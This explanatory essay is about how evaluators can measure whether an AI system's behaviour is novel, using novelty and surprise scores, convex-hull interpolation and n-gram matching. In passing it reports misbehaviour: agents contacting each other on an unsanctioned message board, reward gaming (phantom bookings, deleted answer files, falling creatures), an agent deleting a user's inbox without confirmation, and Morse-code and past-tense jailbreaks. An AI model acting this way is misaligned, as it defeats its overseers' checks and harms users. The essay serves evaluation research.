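# Measuring behaviour a learned system was never trained to produce

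## What "never trained to produce" can mean

Modern AI systems learn from examples and feedback instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so their developers cannot list in advance everything they will do. Occasionally a system does something that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody taught it. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to talk to each other on an unsanctioned message board. Evaluators have to judge whether such a behaviour is new or recombines what the training contained. The phrase "never trained to produce" is not much help to them on its own because it has several meanings, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

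### How a model acquires its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model text from across the internet and have it predict each next word. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the right word becomes more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly, but that does not make it a useful assistant.

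In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the algorithm makes the actions in well-graded attempts more likely and those in badly graded ones less likely. The grade may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Developers also connect models to tools such as a command line or a browser and let them work over many steps. A model used this way is called an agent, and the record of its reasoning, actions and results in one run is called a transcript.

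An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the model tasks, record what it does and score the record. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that evaluators can give different models the same test.

No one writes down a list of behaviours when training a generative model. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021), in *Creativity and Machine Learning*, describe the model's aim as resemblance. The data come from an unknown probability distribution, training fits a second distribution that mimics it, and the model draws its outputs from the second. An output can resemble the data very closely without matching any item in it. Read strictly, "never trained to produce" would therefore apply to a routine apology email if nobody had written that exact email before.

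### Four claims in one phrase

People who say a system was never trained to produce a behaviour usually mean that the behaviour is absent from the training data, that it never earned reward during reinforcement learning, that the system's makers never intended it, or that the evaluators did not expect it.

An invented case shows that some of these claims can be true of a behaviour while others are false. Suppose a company trains an agent to book meeting rooms and rewards it whenever a meeting gets a room. The office manager later discovers that the agent has been reserving rooms for meetings that do not exist and releasing them when a real request arrives. Office workers have long complained about colleagues who do this, so the pretraining text very probably describes it. The training log contains a few runs with phantom bookings, and those runs earned reward because the real meetings got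 their rooms. Most of the evaluators are astonished, but one, who used to run an office, had predicted the behaviour in writing. The makers never intended it, and that is the only one of the four claims that is plainly true.

Suppose the same agent adds up a catering bill whose thirty-one prices have never appeared together anywhere. The sum is absent from the training data and never earned reward, so it passes the two tests for untrained behaviour that sound most objective. But the agent's makers intended it to do sums, no evaluator would be surprised, and nobody would call the result an alarming novelty.

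Each claim needs its own evidence: the training text for the first, the record of rewarded runs for the second, design documents for the third, and predictions written down beforehand for the fourth. The fixes also differ. If a dangerous behaviour comes from the data, developers can filter the data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering kept models from learning about biological threats. If the reward taught the behaviour, developers have to change the reward. If evaluators failed to think of it, they need to widen the tests, whether or not the model is changed.

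Unintended behaviour alone is weak evidence of novelty, because some of it is almost inevitable. The same report explains that the mathematical objective used in training often captures only part of what developers want. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word when its developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful information.

### New compared with what

The first two claims are comparisons, and a comparison needs its terms stated. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in AI*, a survey of research on creative machines, report that researchers typically define novelty as how different an artefact is from other known artefacts in its class, and then choose a distance to measure the difference on selected attributes. Carried over to behaviour, that definition has three parts:

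- a reference set R, the collection against which someone judges the behaviour (the pretraining text, the record of rewarded actions, all published work);
- a behaviour description φ, the level at which someone records the behaviour for comparison (its exact words, its sequence of actions, its strategy);
- a measure of distance d between two descriptions.

The novelty of a behaviour b can then be written, in its simplest form, as the distance to its nearest neighbour:

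novelty(b) = the smallest value of d(φ(b), φ(r)) over all r in R

Changing any one of the three parts can change whether a behaviour counts as new. In the phantom bookings example, if φ is exact wording and R is the pretraining text, a booking titled "Halloran budget sync, provisional" is probably new. If φ is the strategy, "hold a scarce resource under a false name until you need it", the behaviour is very old. If R is the record of rewarded actions, the answer depends on a handful of runs in a log. The distance also matters, because an exact-match test returns only yes or no, while a graded one might count how many steps would have to change to turn one action sequence into the other. "Is it new?" has no answer until someone specifies all three parts, and many disputes about novelty are between people who have specified them differently without noticing.

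### Why "mere interpolation" is ambiguous

"Interpolation" has more than one meaning. People often dismiss an apparently new behaviour as mere interpolation, meaning that the model only fills in gaps between things it has seen. Ismayilzada and colleagues leave open whether the striking outputs of current models reflect a creative process or "powerful interpolation" together with memorisation. In a scheme they take from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, interpolation covers a winning chess strategy that combines existing strategies, extrapolation covers a chess move unrelated to any existing one, and invention covers chess itself. A model is also said to "interpolate" when it fits its training examples with zero error, which describes how it handles old examples, not its new outputs.

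The geometric meaning is the most exact. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) spelled it out after a search of the machine-learning literature for an existing definition came up empty. Write each training example as a list of d numbers, so that it becomes a point in a space of d dimensions. The convex hull of the points x₁, …, x_N is the set of all their weighted averages:

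w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, with every weight at least 0 and all weights adding up to 1

In two dimensions, the convex hull of the training points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as the smallest polygon that contains them all. A new sample counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

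Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took this definition at its word and showed that, for data with many dimensions, interpolation almost never happens. They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Draw N points evenly at random from a ball in d dimensions, and then draw one more. As d grows, the chance that the extra point lands inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is already about 11 trillion points. A photograph in CIFAR, a standard collection of small images, consists of 3,072 numbers, for which the formula gives a threshold with 459 digits. CIFAR has 50,000 training images. (Photographs do not spread evenly through a ball, so the figure is only a rough indication, but there is a lot of room for error in 459 digits.)

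A new point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions. Almost all of the volume in such a space is also near the edge. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the inner ball of radius 0.9 takes up 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003%. Nearly every sample therefore lies near the surface, with few others beyond it to enclose it.

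Real images may lie on a thin, curved surface inside the larger space instead of being random points. Balestriero and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with artificial data placed along a single curve, so that one number fixed each point's position. The number of examples needed still grew exponentially, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. They also examined a trained image network that internally describes each picture with 512 numbers. Using 10 of those numbers, picked at random, they found that 90% of the test images from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since such networks classify images well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to success, and they called for better definitions.

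Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of space. Suppose two artificial neurons respond most strongly to two different tilts of a bar. The training set contains two tilts, and the test set contains tilts between them. On the line of possible tilts, every test point lies inside the hull, which is the segment between the two training points. When one neuron's activity is plotted against the other's, that segment bends into an arc. The hull is then the straight chord between the arc's ends, and every test point lies off it. The same test is therefore interpolation in the space of tilts and extrapolation in the space of neural activity.

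To find out which picture fits real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several to recognise handwritten digits or CIFAR photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer to 16, 8, 4 or 2 and reconstruct the originals from those. The classifier worked as well as before with eight numbers, and sometimes with four. In a space that small, the great majority of test samples lay inside the hull.

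How far this rescues the word "interpolation" is debatable. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) had already rejected the idea of a suitable "imaginary feature space" as unsupported by results, and Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment does answer that objection for small networks. A harder problem is that with few enough dimensions, nearly everything falls inside the hull. In the ten-number test on ImageNet, Balestriero and colleagues found 91% inside the hull for a network with random weights, against 90% for the trained one. Each corner of a many-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the others, but when they compressed the corners with eight standard methods, the resulting pictures no longer showed this. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression has a better claim than most to be the relevant one, since the classifier still worked on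 what was left, but it is still a space that an analyst constructed after the fact.

The more useful result may be Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that, in a 16-number space where about half of the test samples fell inside the hull, distance to the nearest training example was the main predictor of correct classification. Hull membership was unreliable because it leaves out how far a sample is from the training examples. Samples just outside the hull tended to be classified well if they were close to a known example, and samples inside it tended to be classified badly if they were far from any. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) is compatible with this, since it places CIFAR test images outside the hull but not very far out, at about 27% of the hull's diameter.

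All of these experiments used images, which are already lists of numbers. An agent's transcript has no natural coordinates, so anyone who calls an agent's behaviour interpolation needs to specify the space first.

### Boden's distinctions

Outside geometry, the most widely used terms for novelty come from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) separates ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative, for "psychological") from ideas that nobody has had before (H-creative, for "historical"). For machines, the corresponding terms are new to the system and new to the world. In the three-part scheme, choosing between these terms means choosing a reference set.

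In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit even though Shakespeare made the comparison first, but perhaps not if an adult had steered the conversation and mentioned some of the key ideas. A language model is seldom in the girl's position, because its pretraining text very likely includes *Macbeth*, and an evaluator's prompt can easily supply key ideas as the adult did.

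For safety, requiring a behaviour to be new to the world is often too strict. If an agent works out a well-known way of breaking into a server without ever having encountered it, the method is new only to the agent, but that doesn't make the break-in less harmful.

Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an accepted style of thinking, like a driver who turns off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, which makes new ideas possible. Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, had to give up the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring. The first kind surprises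 us with an unlikely combination, the second with an unsuspected possibility within a familiar style, and the third with something that had seemed impossible.

These terms apply fairly well to machines. For example, a variational autoencoder learns a compressed representation of its data and generates outputs by decoding random points in it. Franceschelli and Musolesi class this model as exploratory because it can reach regions of the representation that training didn't cover, though they add that nothing guarantees the results will be novel or valuable. The chess strategy that Hassabis counts as interpolation would be combinational in Boden's terms, which sounds much less dismissive.

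Boden's scheme is hard to apply to harmful behaviour because it requires creative ideas to be valuable, and harmful behaviour is not valuable in the ordinary sense. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe a way round this, which is to read value as effectiveness towards an end, good or bad, so that a new instrument of torture can qualify. Boden also sees no clear-cut line between exploration and transformation. Even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before, so someone must judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. For an AI agent, that judgement depends heavily on who wrote the rules of its task and in how much detail.

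### Why safety evaluators care

Most safety tests check only for dangers their designers thought of. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it. Of these, 170 (81%) test only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that people already anticipate, 5 deal with problems that specialists have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, and 2 look for behaviour nobody foresaw.

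Developers' own plans can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written plans for managing severe risks, gave one framework 0% for its search for unknown risks. The framework required red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, but only once a model had passed a capability threshold, and not explicitly to find unknown risks.

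The failures that testing misses need not be exotic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Both failures were unexpected, even though Morse code and the past tense ordinarily appear in pretraining text, and a tester who thought to try them could have found the failures in an afternoon. A behaviour with no close match in anything the system had met would be a harder problem, because searching the training data for ideas would not have suggested testing for it.

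## Novelty and surprise scores from research on creative machines

To show that a behaviour has no close match, an evaluator needs a way to measure closeness. Researchers who build programs that write tunes, invent recipes or design furniture have worked on this problem for decades, since a program that only reproduces its examples makes nothing new. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity* (Canaan, Menzel and colleagues, 2018) compares the two families of scores they use. Distance-based scores compare a new item with a collection of old ones, while learning-based scores compare it with what an observer expected.

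### Distance from what is already known

Graeme Ritchie, who works on computational creativity, calls the known examples that drive a program its inspiring set. By Ritchie's test, an output is novel if it is not in the set or, more strictly, if it is not too similar to anything in the set. The inspiring set is one choice of reference set, and it suits a program that works from a few hundred recipes. For a language model, it would have to include the pretraining text, the rewarded runs and the prompt, which is a lot of data to search.

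Canaan and colleagues describe two scores that grade the difference. Uniqueness is the nearest-neighbour distance defined earlier. Sparseness is the average distance to the k nearest members of the reference set, r₁ to r_k:

sparseness(b) = [d(b, r₁) + d(b, r₂) + … + d(b, r_k)] / k

The choice of k affects how much a single exact match lowers the score. Suppose an agent does something it has done exactly once before, and the next fourteen nearest behaviours are all at distance 10. Uniqueness is 0 because there is an exact match. Sparseness with k = 15 is 140/15, or about 9.3, which is nearly as high as it would be without the match. Uniqueness is therefore better for checking whether a behaviour has ever happened before, while sparseness is better for finding out whether similar behaviours happen often.

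Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search algorithm made sparseness well known. It belongs to digital evolution, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. Novelty search instead favours candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of the current population and from an archive of earlier novel behaviours. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to an accident. Stanley was breeding pictures on the website Picbreeder, starting from one that looked like an alien face, when the eyes slid down and began to look like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make.

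A search that ignores the goal can reach it more often than one that rewards progress towards it. In *Surprise Search*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis evolved simulated robots to get through a maze with a dead end close to the exit. When the algorithm rewarded closeness to the exit, the robots got stuck in the dead end, and the method did little better than random selection. Novelty search, which ignored the distance to the exit, solved the maze in 48 of 50 attempts, using a robot's final position as the behaviour description and k = 15.

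### Far away and still predictable

A new point can be far from all earlier ones and still be predictable. Canaan and colleagues give the example of a reference set containing (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and a new point, (10, 100). The new point is about 91 units from its nearest neighbour, while consecutive members of the set are at most 5.1 units apart, so a distance-based score will be very high. But in every pair the second number is the square of the first, so an observer who has noticed this can predict the new point's second number exactly from its first.

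A point can also be close to the set but break the rule. For example, (3, 4) breaks the rule but is one unit from (2, 4), closer than any two members of the set are to each other. Surprise also depends on the observer. Someone who had fitted a straight line to the four points (the best one is y = 3x − 1) would have expected 29 where the new point has 100.

| New point | Distance to nearest known point | Error of the straight-line observer | Error of the squares observer |
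|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 100) | 91.3 | 71 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Agents can produce behaviour of the (10, 100) kind. For example, an agent might double its number of requests each time a download fails. After ten failures it would send 1,024 requests at once and bring down the server. No transcript contains anything like that, but anyone who had seen the agent send 2, 4 and then 8 requests could have predicted it.

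Canaan and colleagues regard the division into two families as a teaching aid. Sparseness amounts to a crude predictive model in which distant points are improbable, and a complicated predictive model can be rewritten as a distance in a space with enough dimensions. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) object to blurring the two in *Novelty or Surprise?*, a review that covers psychology, neuroscience and computing. Detecting novelty requires a search of memory, whereas surprise requires a prediction but no search. A locked car door is a familiar sight, but it surprises a driver who has just pressed the unlock button. When a memorable event happens a second time, it may be very improbable without being novel. Even if the two are mathematically interchangeable, separating them is more useful to evaluators, because a claim of novelty needs a record that someone can search, while a claim of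 surprise needs a prediction that someone made.

### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

The simplest learning-based score is surprisal, which depends only on the probability P that the observer gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ P

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with probability 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

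A surprise score depends on which event the observer assigns a probability to. Barto and colleagues relate an example from Günther Palm, who wrote a book on novelty and surprise. A lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is exactly as probable as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, but only the first would make the news. According to Palm, people respond to the probability of getting any draw that fits the same description. Hardly any draws are as simple as the first six numbers, while nearly all fit the description "six scattered numbers".

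Agents' transcripts have the same problem on a larger scale. If a model typically gives each word it writes a probability of one half, a 10,000-word transcript has a surprisal of about 10,000 bits, whether the agent was committing fraud or correcting a typo. Evaluators therefore need to measure the surprisal of a description of the behaviour, such as "the agent contacted another agent", rather than of the transcript itself.

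Surprisal also takes no account of whether the observer learned anything. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed a score that does. The observer starts with several hypotheses M about how the world works and a probability P(M) for each. After seeing data D, the observer updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D)

Bayesian surprise is the relative entropy between the beliefs after and before, summed over all the hypotheses:

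Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

An observation that leaves the beliefs unchanged scores zero, however rare it is. Itti and Baldi named the unit of surprise the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of belief in a single hypothesis.

Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident that a certain behaviour occurs in 0.1% of an agent's runs, and gives the remaining 5% to the hypothesis that it occurs in 10% of them. The behaviour turns up in the very first run. Its probability beforehand was

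P(D) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595

so its surprisal is −log₂ 0.00595, or about 7.4 bits. Most of that probability came from the hypothesis of a high rate, and belief in it rises from 5% to 0.005/0.00595, or about 84%. The Bayesian surprise is

0.84 × log₂(0.84/0.05) + 0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.95) ≈ 3.0 bits

(Relative entropy is not symmetric. With "before" and "after" swapped, the answer is 2.2 bits, so it is worth saying which version one has used.)

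If the behaviour appears again in the second run, surprisal is still 3.6 bits, because it is uncommon even at the high rate. Bayesian surprise is only 0.24 bits, because the evaluator had already mostly changed their mind.

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can move in opposite directions. An evaluator more confident at the start that the rate was low, giving the high rate only 0.5%, would have found the first sighting more improbable, with a surprisal of 9.4 bits. But the evaluator would have learned less from it, because belief in the high rate would have reached only 33%, for a Bayesian surprise of 1.6 bits.

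Random noise is the extreme case. Each frame of static on a television screen is one of a vast number of equally probable patterns, so its surprisal is very high. The first frame may well surprise a viewer who expected the news, but after a while nothing in the static changes the viewer's beliefs, and Bayesian surprise falls to zero. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this contrast the snow-screen paradox. Similarly, if an agent generates a random 256-bit key, the key has 256 bits of surprisal, but an evaluator learns from it only that the key generator works.

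Bayesian surprise can miss behaviour nobody anticipated. Barto and colleagues, adapting an example from Itti and Baldi, describe an observer with two hypotheses that both make an observation improbable. If its probability is 0.1% under both, the observation has about 10 bits of surprisal and zero Bayesian surprise, because it doesn't change how strongly the observer believes either hypothesis. But when none of an evaluator's hypotheses predicts a behaviour, the most likely explanation may be that the list of hypotheses is wrong. The usual fix is to add another hypothesis, "something we haven't thought of". The evaluator then has to guess how probable the behaviour would be under that hypothesis.

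### Trends and expectations

Novelty search drives robots away from places where earlier robots have been. Surprise search, the method that Gravina and colleagues introduced, drives them away from places where the next robots ought to be if the current trend continues. In each generation the algorithm sorts the robots' final positions into clusters. It then matches the centre of each cluster with its centre one generation earlier and extends the line by one step. If a centre has moved from (2, 2) to (4, 3), the prediction for the next generation is (6, 4). A robot's score is its average distance to the n nearest predictions, p₁ to p_n:

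surprise(i) = [d(i, p₁) + … + d(i, p_n)] / n

Gravina and colleagues used n = 1. If (6, 4) is the only prediction, a robot that stops there scores zero even if no robot has been there before. A robot that returns to (2, 2) scores about 4.5, even though that position is not new.

On the maze with the dead end, surprise search succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and needed 21,390 trials on average, while novelty search succeeded in 48 and needed 27,167. The evidence that surprise search is faster is weak. The runs varied so much that a t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09. Gravina and colleagues had also chosen the number of clusters that solved the most mazes, while novelty search ran with settings from earlier work. There is stronger evidence that the predictions contributed to surprise search's performance, because the method performed poorly in a control experiment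 that replaced them with random points.

Developers release models in sequence, which makes departures from a trend a natural thing to measure. If three successive versions ask for unnecessary permissions in 2%, 4% and 6% of runs, a fourth version at 8% continues the trend, while a fourth version that never asks breaks it. (That would be good news, unless the model had started taking the permissions without asking.)

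Kazjon Grace and Mary Lou Maher's *What to Expect When You're Expecting* (2014) connects these scores by treating novelty, surprise and transformation as three kinds of violated expectation. Novelty violates the expectation that new things in a field will keep resembling the old ones. Surprise violates an observer's confident expectation. Transformation violates the expectations of a whole field, so that its members revise their idea of what is possible.

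Grace and Maher also break an expectation into five parts. For the meeting-room agent that reserved rooms for meetings that did not exist, an office manager's expectation might have been:

- predicted, the property in question: how many rooms the agent reserves;
- prediction, the value expected: one;
- scope, the cases that the expectation covers: all of the agent's runs in this office;
- condition, what must already be true: someone has asked for a room;
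- congruence, how well the observation fits: the gap between the rooms reserved and the rooms expected.

The phantom bookings did not violate this expectation. Whenever someone asked for a room, the agent released a phantom booking and the person got one room, so congruence was perfect. The odd behaviour happened when nobody had asked, a case the condition did not cover. Writing down the five parts beforehand makes such a gap visible. Afterwards, people can easily convince themselves that they had expected something else all along, so expert forecasts are much more useful if they are recorded in advance.

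### Severity in place of value

Creativity researchers have never treated novelty as enough on its own, so they pair it with value. A program that prints long strings of random characters scores very high on novelty but, as Canaan and colleagues point out, is not a poem generator. When the scores are used for safety, they rate a course of action rather than a poem, and they pair novelty with the severity of harm rather than with value.

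Canaan and colleagues give an example of why value needs its own measurement. A space probe's model of a planet predicts plenty of ore in one region and little in another, and it is wrong about both. The two discoveries may be equally informative, but only the one in the second region yields ore.

The same is true of the evaluator's calculation above. Surprisal is 7.4 bits and Bayesian surprise is 3.0 bits whether the behaviour is deleting the company's backups or signing off with a limerick, because neither formula includes a term for what the behaviour does.

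Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, handle this by giving harm a function of its own. If h(A) is the harm that an output A would do and M_t stands for what the observer believes at time t, the risk is the harm to be expected given those beliefs:

risk = E[h(A) | M_t]

In the calculation, the first sighting raised the expected rate of the behaviour from about 0.6% of runs to about 8.4%. If losing the backups costs £50,000, the expected loss rises from about £300 a run to about £4,200. The expected loss from limericks stays at zero. The Bayesian update is still useful because it gives the new rate, which an evaluator needs and the surprise score discards.

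Some habits from creativity research are harmful in this setting. One is assuming that interest peaks at a moderate level of novelty, which researchers draw as a hump called a Wundt curve. This is reasonable for dance music, but an evaluator who ranked behaviours this way would put both familiar and very strange dangers at the bottom of the list. Scores based on an archive or on updated beliefs also fall as a behaviour repeats, so an evaluator relying on them would soon overlook an agent that deletes the backups every week.

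Courses of action are also harder to describe than poems. In the maze, only a robot's final position counted, so two robots that reached the same spot by different routes counted as identical. For an agent, the route may be all that matters, since an agent that used its own password and one that used a stolen password can leave the same files behind. Any distance measure that counts edits may also rate a command that deletes the test database as very similar to one that deletes the live database, because the two may differ by a single word.

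Sheth and colleagues report a real case in which an agent running on OpenClaw software had instructions to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's email. During a long session, the software compressed the agent's working memory and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user tried to stop it remotely but failed. Deleting email is an ordinary action, so a novelty or surprise score could have flagged it only if the behaviour description had included the missing confirmation. An evaluator who thought to include that would already have known to look for this kind of failure.

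### Whether safety costs novelty

Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, argue that safety comes at the expense of creativity. They measure novelty as the Bayesian surprise that a new artefact produces when it joins an inspiration set. Lav Varshney's earlier work, *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity*, gives a limit for programs that combine familiar ideas, under which higher quality means lower novelty on average. On a chart of quality against novelty, the achievable artefacts therefore lie under a downward-sloping curve. A safety rule forbids some of them, which shrinks the region under the curve and makes creativity harder.

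The argument holds in a weak form, because removing options can never improve the best one left. The size of the loss depends on how close the forbidden artefacts were to the curve, and it is zero if none were near it. Removing the poisonous recipes from a cookbook, for example, removes few good ones. Varshney and Varshney soften the conclusion by observing that applications that need safety, such as writing boilerplate, tend not to need creativity, while poetry needs creativity but tends not to need safety. Drug discovery is an exception because it needs a great deal of both.

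For measurement, the greater danger is inferring that an output is safe because it is banal. That doesn't follow, even if safe outputs tend to be banal. Instructions for a well-known poison, for example, would get a novelty score near zero.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, discuss open-ended search, in which a system is meant to keep producing new things without a fixed target. Their model for it is biological evolution. They distinguish the experimenter's ideal objective, which includes not causing harm, from the explicit incentives the algorithm applies and from the incentives the resulting agents end up with. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but humans ended up with hunger, which worked well for their ancestors and now contributes to obesity. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually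 a direct translation of the objective. In open-ended search, it is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, so the results are harder to steer.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, but they suggest experiments. One is to run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies drift apart, which would indicate how predictable the search's products are. Another is a benchmark in which novelty search must find as many new ways of moving a robot as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. The wall test is separate from the novelty score and can rule out a movement however high it scores. The test is also demanding, because the algorithm has to predict crashes.

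Sheth and colleagues, building on this work, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. Let L(M_t, A) be the observer's prediction error for output A, using only what the observer had learned by time t. The system is novel if, for any later output, an even later one has a higher expected error for an observer who stopped learning at t. It is learnable if watching for longer lowers the error:

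E[L(M_t′, A)] < E[L(M_t, A)] for t < t′, where A is an output that comes after both

Television static fails the second condition, since even a year of watching it does not help an observer predict it. Sheth and colleagues worry that an observer will judge a system's current outputs safe and assume the verdict covers later ones, which by definition will be harder to predict. They want novelty measures that also account for how close a behaviour is to a safety limit, and they suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviours already known to be safe. They also describe an "impossible triangle" in which a system can't maximise safety, speed and novelty at once. They support this claim with argument and examples, but it goes beyond what their definitions imply.

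### What surprised the experimenters in digital evolution

The best collection of cases for testing these scores comes from digital evolution. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of results that had surprised them, received 90, and published 32. Some of the evolved programs exploited a badly chosen fitness score or a bug. Others did better than anyone had thought possible, or reinvented something found in nature.

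In a 1994 project, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped they would evolve legs or wriggle like snakes, but they grew tall and rigid and fell over, which covered ground quickly in such a short test. In another project, GenProg, a program for repairing faulty software, made a broken sorting routine return an empty list, because the tests checked only that nothing in the output was out of order. On another task, one of GenProg's candidate programs deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which every candidate received full marks.

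Falling over and deleting a file would both have novelty scores of zero if the behaviour description were the action and the reference set were all known behaviour. Both were surprising because the experimenters expected something else, and Lehman and colleagues accordingly define surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn about hindsight bias, since most of the stories seem obvious once explained. The collection can't show how often such surprises occur, because it consists of the best stories that people chose to send in. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out.

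In several of the stories, someone first noticed an improbable score. When an experimenter tried to evolve jumping creatures, some individuals scored nearly ten times better than before. The experimenter watched them and found that they were not jumping. Each had a body like a long pole with a large head on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air, and the score measured how high the foot got. GenProg's perfect scores appeared suddenly, after several generations without any. An evaluator can apply surprisal to task scores far more easily than to transcripts, because a score is a single number that can be compared with earlier scores. This will catch only the exploits that improve the score by an implausible amount, and someone still has to check what the system did.

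A score also covers only what the evaluator observes. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms whose rate of replication could not improve, so his system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered them. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so one that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. Novelty scores computed from the isolated tests would have missed the faster replication, because the organisms did not show it there.

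None of these results hurt anyone, but one shows that a difference score is a poor measure of danger. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Feldt expected slow progress but almost immediately got near-perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. A sparseness score might well have flagged these brake settings as unusual, but it would also have flagged unusual settings that really did land the plane gently.

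## Searching the training text for a match

The obvious thing to compare a language model's output with is the text it learned from. If the output appears there word for word, the model may have copied it. Finding nothing similar makes it more plausible that nobody taught the model to produce it. To check, an evaluator has to search billions of words and decide what counts as a match.

### Matching runs of words

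The simplest kind of match is the same words in the same order. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, or of n tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The n-gram novelty of an output is the share of its n-grams that occur nowhere in the corpus, meaning the collection of training text:

n-gram novelty = (n-grams in the output that are absent from the corpus) / (all n-grams in the output)

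Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, give a small example that uses letters in place of words. The corpus contains only "hello" and "world", and the output is "lloyd". One of the five letters (y) is new, so 1-gram novelty is 1/5. Of the four pairs, "ll" and "lo" occur in the corpus but "oy" and "yd" do not, so 2-gram novelty is 2/4. Novelty is 2/3 for runs of three letters and 2/2 for runs of four. It rises with n because a long run can match only if every shorter run inside it also matches. A novelty figure therefore means little unless n is given, because almost any sentence is old at n = 1 and new at n = 50.

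To avoid picking an n, Merrill and colleagues also record, for each position in the output, the length of the longest run ending there that occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd" the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which average 1.4.

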